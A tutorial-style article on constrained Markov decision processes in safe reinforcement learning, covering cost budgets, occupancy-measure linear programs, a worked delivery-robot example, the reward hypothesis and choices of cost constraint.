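# Constrained Markov decision processes and cost constraints in safe reinforcement learning

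## What a constrained Markov decision process is

A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, is a mathematical model of an agent that makes a sequence of decisions to earn reward and must keep one or more separate costs within fixed limits. A delivery robot might earn reward for each parcel it delivers and incur a cost for each collision. Operations researchers developed CMDPs to control queues and communication networks. CMDPs are now the most common way to state the problem in safe reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error without doing unacceptable damage.

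The model extends an older one, the Markov decision process (MDP), and takes most of its vocabulary from there.

### States, actions and rewards

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines an MDP by sets of states and actions, a transition function, a reward function and a discount factor. A state $s$ describes the agent's situation at one moment, and an action $a$ is something the agent can do in that state. The transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that the next state is $s'$ if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. The reward $r(s,a)$ is a number the agent receives for taking action $a$ in state $s$.

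The information in a state depends on the problem. In *Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Singh, Gupta and Shroff (2023) describe a battery-powered wireless transmitter that holds data packets in a queue and sends them over an unreliable channel. The state is the length of the queue and the current condition of the channel. The action is the transmission power, and higher power gives a packet a better chance of arriving.

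The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 two steps from now counts as 8.1. For tasks with a definite end, researchers often drop the discount and add up the rewards.

A policy, written $\pi$, is the agent's rule for acting: $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that it picks action $a$ in state $s$. Some policies always pick the same action in a given state, and others leave the choice partly to chance. One run of the task from start to finish is an episode, and the return is the total reward, discounted or not, that the policy collects over it. Since luck plays a part, the return differs from one episode to the next, and the usual objective is its average, the expected return:

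$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\, r(s_0, a_0) + \gamma\, r(s_1, a_1) + \gamma^2\, r(s_2, a_2) + \cdots \right]$$

If the transition probabilities are known, the policy with the highest $J(\pi)$ can be computed. In reinforcement learning, the agent does not know these probabilities at first and has to learn from the results of its actions.

Three further quantities recur in nearly every algorithm, and Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set them out together. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ onward if the agent follows $\pi$. The action-value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ first and follows $\pi$ from then on. Subtracting one from the other gives the advantage function:

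$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

The advantage measures how much better or worse an action is than what the policy does on average in that state. Many training methods shift probability toward actions with a positive advantage, a little at a time.

### Costs, budgets and the feasible set

A CMDP keeps all of this and adds cost functions $c_1, \dots, c_m$, each with a budget $d_1, \dots, d_m$. A cost function works like a second reward function with the opposite meaning: at each step it records how much of some unwanted thing occurred. It may be a simple indicator, 1 if the agent entered a forbidden area and 0 otherwise, or a graded measure of damage. Its expected total is defined in the same way as the expected return:

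$$J_{c_i}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\, c_i(s_0, a_0) + \gamma\, c_i(s_1, a_1) + \gamma^2\, c_i(s_2, a_2) + \cdots \right]$$

The problem is then to

$$\text{maximize } J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{c_i}(\pi) \le d_i \ \text{ for every } i.$$

A policy that meets all of these limits is called feasible, and the feasible set contains all such policies. The agent's task is to find the policy in that set with the highest expected return. The set can be empty, because a designer can set a cost limit lower than any policy could achieve. Kushwaha and colleagues assume that the limits can be met.

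Value and advantage functions have cost counterparts. The cost value function gives the expected future cost from a state, and the cost advantage is how much an action adds to expected cost compared with the policy's usual behavior. An algorithm for a CMDP therefore weighs a cost estimate for each action in addition to the reward estimate that an ordinary algorithm uses.

In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent maximizes reward while keeping cost within a limit. The optimization problem that Gu and colleagues write only bounds the cost, although they describe the goal as maximizing reward and minimizing cost. A policy that meets the limit gains nothing by lowering its cost further, and if reaching the limit allows more reward, the best policy will reach it.

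### A delivery robot with two routes

Suppose a robot carries one parcel per trip and can take either of two routes.

| Route | Reward per trip | Probability of a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | 0.05 |
| Long | 6 | 0.01 |

Each trip is an episode with a single decision, so discounting has no effect. A collision has a cost of 1, so the expected cost of a trip equals the probability of a collision. The budget is $d = 0.02$ per trip, which allows an average of two collisions per hundred trips.

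A robot that always takes the short route has an expected return of 10 and an expected cost of 0.05, which exceeds the budget of 0.02, so this policy is infeasible. Always taking the long route is feasible, with an expected return of 6 and an expected cost of 0.01, half the budget. For a robot that currently always takes the long route, the short route has a reward advantage of $10 - 6 = 4$ and a cost advantage of $0.05 - 0.01 = 0.04$. An algorithm that used only the reward advantage would switch to the short route. If the budget were 0.005, the feasible set would be empty, because even the long route's expected cost exceeds that. With a budget of 0.02, it remains to be determined whether some policy has an expected return above 6 and stays within the budget.

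The standard constraint limits only the average cost, so a single episode can far exceed the budget. In the example, a trip with a collision has a cost of 1, fifty times the budget, and the constraint permits such trips if they are rare enough. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) makes the same point with a model of an industrial process that should not exceed a maximum temperature. Keeping the expected cost under its threshold gives a statistical guarantee over many episodes but does not rule out overheating in any one of them. To address this gap, *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes checking each action, just before the agent takes it, against a limit that depends on how much of the budget remains. Other constraints bound the probability of a bad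 episode or the cost of every step, but bounding the average is the usual choice.

### From queues to safe exploration

Averaging suited the field where the framework began. Kallenberg (2013), in *Derman's book as inspiration*, traces the study of MDPs with added constraints to a chapter of Cyrus Derman's 1970 book on Markovian decision processes. He gives inventory management as a typical use, where the aim is to keep total costs down while holding shortages below a given number. Many later problems came from computer networks. Loading a network more heavily raises both the traffic it carries and the time each message waits, and Lazar (1983), in *Optimal flow control of a class of queueing networks in equilibrium*, worked out how to carry the most traffic under a limit on average delay. Beutler and Ross (1985), in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, treated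 the general problem of maximizing average reward under a hard limit on average cost, with applications such as limiting how often a system crashes. They preferred long-run averages because communication systems handle so many messages that the average soon describes the service people get. Later networks mixed voice, video and data, each with its own bounds on delay and loss, as Altman describes in *Applications of Markov Decision Processes in Communication Networks*. Eitan Altman's 1999 book, *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, brought the theory together, and most papers on safe reinforcement learning still cite it for the definition. It shows that a finite CMDP with a feasible policy has an optimal policy that does not change over time, though that policy may have to choose some actions at random.

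Reinforcement learning researchers were already building constrained algorithms for neural networks when Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning*, proposed making constraints the standard formalism for safe exploration, the problem of avoiding harm while an agent is still learning. OpenAI released the paper in November 2019 with a set of simulated robot tasks. Its announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), gave the example of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having to experience them. The three researchers wanted the field to separate safety requirements from task performance and write them as constraints, but did not argue for any particular algorithm. The field has largely done so. Kushwaha and colleagues call the CMDP the prevalent formalism of recent years, and *SGPC*, a method published in November 2026, still starts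 from the same reward, cost and cost limit $d$.

### Why not subtract a penalty?

Ray and colleagues give two reasons against the alternative of keeping an ordinary MDP and subtracting a penalty from the reward for each collision. First, a designer who wants at most two collisions per hundred trips cannot tell before training how large the penalty should be. Too small a penalty produces an unsafe agent, and too large a one may produce an agent that learns nothing. We could calculate the penalty for the delivery robot, but only because the table gives the collision probabilities, which a robot that has not yet driven either route does not have. A budget, by contrast, is in units that people can discuss, such as collisions per trip. Second, even a penalty that eventually leads to a safe policy does not limit collisions during training.

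The CMDP handles the choice of penalty more convincingly than it handles safety during learning. It defines which policies are acceptable, but a learning algorithm may try many unacceptable ones before it finds a good one. Ray and colleagues say that the framework does not by itself keep exploration within the constraints, so additional methods are needed.

In a constrained Markov decision process, the budget marks the level below which further reductions in a cost no longer make the system meaningfully safer. Multi-objective reinforcement learning also keeps several goals separate, but it has no standard equivalent of this budget.

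The most serious criticism, which Ray and colleagues address themselves, is that people write cost functions just as they write reward functions, and can make the same mistakes. On this view, constraints only move the alignment problem, the problem of getting an agent to do what its users intend, from one function to another. Ray and colleagues reply that methods for learning a reward from human judgments can also learn a cost. They conjecture that a learned cost will transfer between tasks better than a learned reward, because a rule against striking people applies whatever the robot is building. That is plausible, but their experiments used hand-written costs and did not test it. The reply also doesn't resolve the main criticism, since constraining the wrong quantity still doesn't protect people. Separating the cost from the reward does, however, let people inspect, measure and correct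 the cost without changing the reward.

### The order of work

The problems in applying the framework arise in a rough order. If the process is small and its probabilities are known, a standard calculation finds the best feasible policy, and the robot's choice of route is simple enough to work out by hand. In a larger problem, someone has to decide what counts as a cost and how much of it to allow before training the agent. One family of training methods penalizes cost and adjusts the penalty's weight as the agent learns, and another restricts how far each update can move the policy. Both can exceed the cost limit during training, so researchers count the violations, and some try to prevent them from the first step. If nobody can write the constraint down, an algorithm can try to infer it from the behavior of people who already respect it. Even a policy that stays within the limit needs checking,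 because an agent can keep the recorded cost low while causing harm that isn't recorded. All of these problems also arise, usually in a harder form, when the agent is a language model, a physical robot or a program with access to other people's software.

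## Solving a small problem exactly

When the transition probabilities are known and there are few enough states to list, linear programming can find the best feasible policy. This standard method maximizes a weighted sum of variables under linear equations and inequalities. The variables are usually how often the agent takes each action in each state, and the policy is calculated from these frequencies afterwards. Action probabilities are poor variables because changing what the agent does in one state can also change how often it reaches other states, so the return is not a weighted sum of those probabilities.

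### Occupancy measures and the linear program

The occupancy measure of a policy $\pi$ is the discounted share of time that the policy spends on each pair of state and action:

$$x_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\left[\, p_0(s,a) + \gamma\, p_1(s,a) + \gamma^2\, p_2(s,a) + \cdots \right]$$

Here $p_t(s,a)$ is the probability that the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $t$, counting from 0. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to 1. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, explains much of the theory with a process that has two states, left and right. The agent can stay or move right when it is in the left state, but can only stay when it is in the right state. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that starts in the left state and moves immediately spends a 0.1 share of its discounted time moving right and a 0.9 share staying in the right state.

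A state and action always have the same expected reward, however the agent got there, so the return depends only on these shares:

$$(1-\gamma)\,J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} x_\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a)$$

The same equation holds for each cost, with $c_i$ in place of $r$. Return and cost are both linear in $x$, as linear programming requires.

Not every set of shares is possible, because an agent can only be in a state if it started there or arrived from somewhere. If $\mu(s)$ is the probability of starting in state $s$, the shares must satisfy a flow equation for every state:

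$$\sum_a x(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mu(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\, x(s',a')$$

The left side is the time spent in $s$, and the right side adds up starts and arrivals. In the example, the agent never starts on the right and every step it takes leads there, so the equation gives $0 + 0.9 \times (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.9$, as it should. Any nonnegative numbers that satisfy these equations are the occupancy measure of some policy. The complete linear program is

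$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{maximize}\quad & \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,r(s,a)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \text{the flow equation for every state},\\
& \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,c_i(s,a) \le (1-\gamma)\,d_i \ \text{ for every } i,\\
& x(s,a) \ge 0 .
\end{aligned}
$$

Without the budget lines, the program solves an ordinary MDP. A set of lecture notes, *Linear programming formulation*, gives the ease of adding constraints as a benefit of this method over others: a new budget is one more inequality. To read a policy off the solution, divide the time spent on each action by the total time in that state:

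$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{x(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} x(s,a')}$$

If the total is zero, the agent never visits the state and any action will do.

### The robot's best policy

The delivery robot makes one decision per trip, so $\gamma$ can be 0 and the shares are simply the probabilities of taking each route. The program becomes

$$\text{maximize } 10\,x_{\text{short}} + 6\,x_{\text{long}} \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{\text{short}} + x_{\text{long}} = 1, \quad 0.05\,x_{\text{short}} + 0.01\,x_{\text{long}} \le 0.02 .$$

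Replacing $x_{\text{long}}$ with $1 - x_{\text{short}}$ turns the expected cost into $0.01 + 0.04\,x_{\text{short}}$, which reaches 0.02 when $x_{\text{short}} = 0.25$. The best feasible policy therefore takes the short route on a random 25% of trips.

| Trips by the short route | Expected return | Expected cost | Within the budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 25% | 7 | 0.02 | Yes |
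| 50% | 8 | 0.03 | No |
| 100% | 10 | 0.05 | No |

The optimal policy uses the whole budget, so it leaves no room for error. If the short route's true collision probability were 0.06 instead of 0.05, the same policy would have an expected cost of 0.0225, which exceeds the budget.

Could a designer get this policy by charging the robot a fixed price $\lambda$ for each collision? The short route would then be worth $10 - 0.05\lambda$ on average, and the long route $6 - 0.01\lambda$. The two tie at

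$$\lambda = \frac{10 - 6}{0.05 - 0.01} = 100 .$$

No fixed penalty singles out the optimal policy, which takes the short route on a quarter of trips. If the penalty is below 100, the robot always takes the short route and exceeds the budget. If it is above 100, the robot always takes the long route and gives up a return of 1. At exactly 100, both routes and every mixture of them are worth 5, so taking the short route every time scores as well as the optimal policy.

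The price of 100 measures how much a larger budget would raise the return. Raising the budget from 0.02 to 0.021 would let the robot take the short route on 27.5% of trips and raise the return by 0.1, which is 100 per unit of cost. The price also gives the best achievable return, $5 + 100 \times 0.02 = 7$, but not the policy that achieves it. Szepesvári uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that the right price is enough to find that policy, and illustrates the problem with rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each option a third of the time, every strategy earns Alice the same, so she cannot work out her best strategy from his. She should still play each option a third of the time, because Bob could change his strategy to exploit anything else. Similarly, taking the short route on 25% of trips is the only mixture that gives the designer no reason to change the price.

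A penalty on only the part of the expected cost above the budget can single out the optimum. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on a constrained training method, discusses penalties of this kind. If the robot loses $\rho$ times the excess, then for any $\rho$ above 100 its score rises until the short route's share reaches 25% and falls after that, so the optimum is the only best choice. If it loses $\rho$ times the square of the excess, it exceeds the budget by $50/\rho$ for large enough $\rho$, and even at $\rho = 50{,}000$ its expected cost is 0.021. According to *CSPO*, smooth penalties like the square generally match the constrained problem only as $\rho$ grows without limit, and large coefficients can make deep reinforcement learning noisy and overcautious. Neither penalty is a reward in the usual sense, because each depends on an average over many trips rather than on what happens in a single trip.

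Fixed penalties do even worse if the robot must always take the same route. A third route with a reward of 6.8 and a collision probability of 0.02 would be the best single route within the budget. But no fixed penalty would make it the best choice, because it beats the long route only at penalties below 80 and the short route only at penalties above about 107. *Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, explains that a fixed weighted sum can reach only those trade-offs on the convex envelope, the outer boundary formed by mixing the available options. The third route lies inside that boundary because mixing the short and long routes gives a reward of 7 at the same collision probability.

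### How constrained optima differ from ordinary ones

The linear program also explains why the best policies can be stationary, meaning that they depend only on the current state. A policy could use its whole history, for instance by driving more carefully after a collision, but this gains nothing under an expected-cost constraint. Szepesvári's proof takes any history-dependent policy, computes its occupancy measure and uses the ratio above to define a stationary policy. Once the new policy's action probabilities are fixed, the flow equations have only one solution, which is the original policy's occupancy measure. The two policies therefore have the same return and the same costs.

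This argument holds only if the reward and costs share one discount factor. *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* treats problems with several discount factors, such as production on different time scales, and finds optimal policies that follow a fixed, nonrandom rule only after some number of steps.

An optimal policy needs little randomness, because a solvable linear program of this kind has an optimal solution at a corner of its feasible region, where the number of positive variables is at most the number of constraint lines. An ordinary MDP with $n$ states has $n$ flow equations. If the agent visits every state, each state needs at least one positive variable, so each gets exactly one and the policy is deterministic. Adding $K$ budgets adds $K$ lines, which allows at most $K$ extra actions. The robot has one state and one budget, and its optimal policy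 uses the one extra action allowed. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves the same bound for processes with infinitely many states. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that with long-run averages an agent never has to randomize in more than $K$ states.

An ordinary MDP also has a single deterministic policy that is best from every starting state, but a constrained MDP may not. The two-state example shows this with $\gamma = 0$, so only the first step counts. Staying on the left has a reward and a cost of 0, while moving right has a reward and a cost of 1. An agent that starts on the right earns a reward of 1 and has a cost of $-1$, which is a credit. The budget is 0.

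| Episodes that start on the left | Best probability of moving right | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 75% | 1/3 | 0.5 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

Credits from episodes that start on the right offset the cost of moves in episodes that start on the left. As left starts become more common, the credits offset less of that cost. With 75% left starts, the best deterministic policy is to stay, with a return of only 0.25. This dependence on starting points matters for safety because conditions change after training. A policy designed for an even split would always move right, and if 75% of episodes then started on the left, its expected cost would be 0.5 against a budget of 0.

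Requiring a deterministic policy can also make the computation much harder. Feinberg (2000) showed in *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* that finding the best one is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in all cases. His proof uses the Hamiltonian cycle problem, the problem of deciding whether some route through a network visits every point once and returns to the start. Szepesvári gives a version of the proof for finding any feasible policy. Towns are states, one-way roads are actions, and the agent receives a reward of 1 whenever it leaves its home town. The value of rewards halves at each step. A deterministic policy that returns home every $m$ steps collects $1/(1 - 0.5^m)$, so its return determines the length of its loop. With four towns, a full tour collects 16/15 and a loop of three collects 8/7. A deterministic policy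 can therefore meet two constraints that together require exactly 16/15 only if a full tour exists.

If the agent may randomize, linear programming answers the same feasibility question efficiently. With a single budget, feasibility is easy to check even for deterministic policies, by comparing the lowest achievable cost with the budget. Finding the best deterministic policy is still NP-hard, but McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, showed how to approximate it as closely as desired in polynomial time, settling a question that had been open for nearly 25 years. His algorithm looks for the lowest-cost policy that reaches a target return. It tracks how much return the agent still has to collect and rounds those amounts so that there are few enough to search.

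### Can a single reward replace a constraint?

Szepesvári wrote his essay partly to examine the reward hypothesis of Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. According to Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, Sutton proposed in 2004 that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing the expected total of one reward signal. The idea is influential enough that *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) names it as one of its three dogmas. If the hypothesis is right without qualification, any budget could be rewritten as part of a reward.

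As shown above, every finite MDP has a deterministic optimal policy whatever its reward function, but some constrained problems, including the robot's, do not. A constrained problem therefore cannot always be turned into an ordinary MDP with the same states and actions. For this reason, Szepesvári objects that the hypothesis is too limiting for problems with constraints.

In *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) extend this result to the larger class of goals that minimize a convex function of the occupancy measure, such as spreading time as evenly as possible over all states and actions. They prove that for some of these goals no fixed reward has the same set of optimal policies, so the reward in their title is one that changes. They set up a game in which one player keeps revising the reward and the other keeps learning to maximize it, and prove that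 the average of the learner's policies approaches the optimum. If the penalty for a collision kept moving above and below 100, the robot would switch between always taking one route and always taking the other, and the average could settle at 25%. Methods that adjust $\lambda$ during training build on the same idea. The guarantee covers only the average, and the policy at any particular moment may be far from it.

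Another way to make a single reward work is to add information to the agent's state. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third place between them. From the middle, a deterministic policy always goes to the same region, so it never visits the other. Choosing randomly between the available moves solves the problem, but no fixed weighting of the rewards reliably produces that policy. The paper adds the current multipliers to the state, which in effect shows which region the agent has visited too little. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then train the agent, as long as the multipliers keep updating while it operates. This doesn't contradict Szepesvári's result, which is about rewards on the original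 states.

The answer also depends on what it means for a reward to express a goal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that if the goal is one particular deterministic policy, some reward always makes it optimal. They prefer a stricter test, in which the reward must rank all policies correctly, because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment and the reward must therefore distinguish better imperfect policies from worse ones. They prove that maximizing one quantity subject to a threshold on another fails this test except in degenerate cases, such as when every policy meets the threshold. In the robot example, the policy improves as the short route's share rises from 0 to 25% and becomes unacceptable beyond 25%. Under any single reward, the expected total changes linearly with that share, so it cannot rise and then fall.

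Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly when the hypothesis holds. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between probability distributions over histories, and prove that a reward can represent those preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms. Four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory, and the fifth governs how preferences carry over time. Constrained goals can break two of the standard ones, and the robot's goal breaks both:

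- Independence requires that if one option is better than another, it stays better when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third. Always taking the long route is better than always taking the short one, which breaks the budget. Now use each option on 25% of trips and take the long route on the rest. The first mixture is still the long route every time, with a return of 6, while the second is the optimum, with a return of 7.
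- Continuity requires that if one option is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some mixture of the best and worst is exactly as good as the middle one. Take the optimum, the long route and the short route, in that order. Mixing any amount of the short route into the optimum breaks the budget and makes the result worse than the long route, so there is no break-even point.

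Bowling and colleagues' own example for independence is sound. Their printed example for continuity mistakenly treats an outcome that meets the constraint as infeasible, but the robot example shows that their conclusion is right.

Szepesvári therefore agrees with Bowling and colleagues that a fixed reward on the original states cannot replace every constraint. A strict budget may still not be a reasonable goal, because it seems odd to accept an expected cost of 0.02 and reject 0.0201 however much reward it brings. A designer who knew that a collision was as bad as losing 150 units of reward would always send the robot by the long route and would not need a budget. But few designers know such a figure, and a limit may come from a regulator who has no interest in the robot's reward. A budget is most useful in those cases, even if it does not fit the axioms of a perfectly consistent decision-maker.

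### When the best policy is a lottery

An optimal policy that randomizes can be hard to defend. McMahan gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. Szepesvári mentions a website that rolls dice to decide what each customer sees, and doubts that its operators could explain or account for the result. He notes that controlled pseudorandom numbers would let engineers reproduce a decision but would not make it easier to justify.

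The randomness is not always necessary. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies* proves that with one constraint on a long-run average, a fixed schedule can do as well as a random policy. The robot could take the short route on every fourth trip and get the same averages, 7 and 0.02. This schedule is not stationary, because the robot has to count its trips, but people can predict it.

A rota does not make the policy spread the risk more evenly. The short route carries a quarter of the trips but accounts for five-eighths of all collisions, so a low average across both routes is little comfort to people who live along the short one.

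The constraint also allows the robot to choose its route at random just once, before its first trip, with a 25% chance of taking the short route on every trip. The expected cost is still 0.02 per trip, but most operators would find this arrangement much worse, because one robot in four would exceed the budget for its entire working life. Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum, in *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs*, study when a randomized policy can be split into a mixture of this kind, made up of simpler policies, including deterministic ones.

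All of this follows from bounding the average cost. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that when the budget must hold at every moment of every run, a deterministic policy can do as well as any randomized one, but finding the best policy is NP-hard even with one state and two actions. The robot could not meet its budget in this form, because a single collision would exceed it and both routes carry some risk of collision.

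## Writing the cost function and setting the budget

The designer has to write the cost function and set the budget, both of which a linear program takes as given. This means choosing which event to record, how much each occurrence counts, and the period over which costs add up, and then setting a limit. The limit can apply to the average episode, the worst few episodes, or every episode, and this choice matters most when the harm is rare and severe.

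### Why safety gets its own function

Ray and colleagues base their argument for a separate cost function on safety engineering, where making a system safe means keeping it away from hazards, the circumstances that lead to harm. Such requirements are fully met once the agent is within the budget, whereas more deliveries are always better.

A budget also keeps its meaning when the reward changes. Suppose the delivery robot loses 110 units of reward for each collision. The long route is then worth $6 - 1.1 = 4.9$ and the short route $10 - 5.5 = 4.5$, so the robot takes the long one. If customers start paying more and the short route's reward rises to 11, that route is worth 5.5. The robot switches to it and has five times as many collisions, even though the collision penalty hasn't changed. Under a budget of 0.02, it would take the short route on 25% of trips both before and after the change.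 *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns more generally that an agent with a collision penalty of 100 may still choose to collide if it expects more reward elsewhere, or if its value estimates are poor in unfamiliar situations.

Penalty weights become harder to set as the number of penalties grows. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, measured this on a navigation task like those in video game development. The agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time. They tried seven weights for each penalty, from a tenth of the main reward's scale to ten times it. With only the marker rule, all seven weights produced an agent that obeyed it. With the lava rule added, 2 of 49 combinations produced an agent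 that obeyed both rules and did the main task well. With all three rules, none of the 343 combinations did. This was one task, and a finer search or an experienced engineer might have found a good combination, but few projects have the resources for 343 training runs.

Ray and colleagues also conjecture that "don'ts" transfer between tasks better than "dos". They reason that learning algorithms need less data when they can exploit a problem's structure, and that dividing behavior into things to do and things to avoid is useful structure. But some "don'ts" are as task-specific as any reward. For example, a rule against touching people suits a delivery robot but would stop a nursing robot from doing its job.

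### What to count

The designer must first choose whether to assign a cost to the harm itself or to the hazard that can lead to it. In Safety Gym, Ray and colleagues' set of simulated tasks, some costs are for touching fragile vases, and others are for entering circles on the floor that mark dangerous areas but have no physical effect. A cost on hazards gives the agent feedback before anyone gets hurt. On the long route the delivery robot has about one collision per hundred trips, so it would learn slowly from collisions alone. A cost for passing within half a meter of a pedestrian would teach it faster. But the budget would then limit close passes, and the designer would have to establish how they relate to collisions, because the agent could stay within that budget and still collide too often. If nobody can specify which events should have a cost, an algorithm may be able to infer the constraint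 from people's behavior.

The next choice is how much each occurrence counts. By default, Safety Gym's costs are indicators, either 0 or 1 at each step. Roy and colleagues recommend indicators because they make the budget easy to read. If $Z = 1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \cdots$ is the total weight of all steps in an episode, then

$$J_c(\pi) = Z \cdot \Pr(\text{the event occurs at a given step}),$$

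where the probability weights each step by its discount. Dividing the budget by $Z$ therefore gives a permitted rate between 0 and 1, such as "on lava at most 1% of the time". A designer can also turn a prohibition into a requirement by costing the steps at which the event does not happen. Replacing a penalty with a bonus is riskier, because an agent may prolong an episode to collect bonuses or end it early to escape penalties.

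An indicator counts steps, so a robot that leans on a parked car for 50 steps has the same cost as one that bumps into 50 cars. It also treats a scratch and a serious injury alike. The designer could count an injury as 200 scratches, but this requires an exchange rate between two harms, and constraints were meant to avoid the similar problem of setting one between harm and reward.

Separate cost functions with separate budgets avoid that exchange rate. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) compared the two designs on a task in which a simulated car drives to goals among dangerous areas and vases. With one limit on the summed cost, the agent had an average return of 12.5 and a total cost of 17.2. With a limit of 15 on each of three costs (dangerous areas, touching vases and setting vases in motion), the average return rose to 14.15 and the total cost fell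 to 12.45. Separate limits also made it possible to see which rule was restricting the agent. Relaxing the limit on touching vases barely changed how often the car touched them.

### How long harm counts

Discounting makes less sense for injuries than for money, where a payment today is worth more than the same payment next year. An agent can meet a budget on discounted cost by postponing harm. With a discount factor of 0.99, harm at step 500 counts $0.99^{500} \approx 0.0066$ as much as the same harm at step 0, so about 152 collisions at step 500 count the same as one at the start.

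In their experiments, Ray and colleagues sum the costs over an episode of fixed length. How strict a limit is then depends on that length, because a limit of 25 is much looser for an episode of 100 steps than for one of 1,000. A limit on the average cost per step works for any length, but the agent can lower its average by adding steps that incur no cost. For example, a robot that has one collision in 1,000 steps can halve its collision rate by standing still for another 1,000.

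Using different discount factors for reward and cost also gives up the proof that some best policy depends only on the current state.

### How much to allow

Ray and colleagues define the costs in Safety Gym but leave the budget to the human designer. Roy and colleagues point out that a budget is hard to choose by intuition when the cost is an arbitrary number. They describe earlier researchers who first trained an agent without constraints and then picked limits from the range of its costs. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) set their Safety Gym budget to the average cost of an unconstrained agent. This is convenient for comparing algorithms, but the unconstrained agent already meets such a budget on average, and its average cost is no evidence of what cost people should accept.

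A better approach is to compare the returns an agent achieves under different budgets. Moghimi and Ávila Pires train one agent on budgets drawn at random between 0 and 30 and give it the budget as an input, so an operator can change the limit without retraining. Plotting return against budget then shows how much the return changes as the budget increases. The operator must still judge whether a higher return is worth the extra harm, but can see where a stricter limit would barely reduce the return. In most of their tasks that limit a robot's speed, changing the budget hardly affected the return.

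Setting a budget of zero for a dangerous event can leave no feasible policy, or only policies that do nothing useful. The delivery robot has no feasible policy at zero, because its lowest achievable expected cost is 0.01, on the long route. If it could also stay in the depot, with a reward and a cost of 0, a zero budget would be feasible, but the robot would never deliver anything. Moghimi and Ávila Pires's car came close to this outcome. With all three budgets at zero, its average return fell to −0.33, and its total cost was still 4.3. On an easier version of the task with fewer obstacles, their agent kept a high return and a cost near zero, so a zero budget can work if the environment offers a safe way to do the task.

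### Average, tail or every episode

Let $C = c_0 + c_1 + \cdots$ be the total cost of one episode. The main kinds of constraint limit different features of $C$.

| Constraint | Formula |
|---|---|
| Expected total cost | $\mathbb{E}[C] \le d$ |
| Chance | $\Pr(C > d) \le \delta$ |
| Conditional value at risk | $\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(C) \le d$ |
| Per-state | $\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[c(s,a)] \le d$ for every state $s$ |
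| Almost-sure | $\Pr(C \le d) = 1$ |
| Anytime | $\Pr(c_0 + \cdots + c_t \le d \text{ for every } t) = 1$ |

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average cost of the worst share $\beta$ of episodes. The formula that researchers use to compute it is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(C) = \min_\nu \left\{ \nu + \frac{1}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}[\max(C - \nu, 0)] \right\}.$$

The best $\nu$ is the cost at which the worst share begins, and the second term adds the average excess over it.

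Comparing two robots shows how much the choice matters. One has a single collision on 2% of its trips. The other has 200 collisions on one trip in 10,000, perhaps because its brakes fail in a crowd, and none on the rest.

| Measure | One collision on 2% of trips | 200 collisions on one trip in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Chance of any collision | 2% | 0.01% |
| CVaR, worst 2% of trips | 1 | 1 |
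| CVaR, worst 1% | 1 | 2 |
| CVaR, worst 0.1% | 1 | 20 |
| CVaR, worst 0.01% | 1 | 200 |

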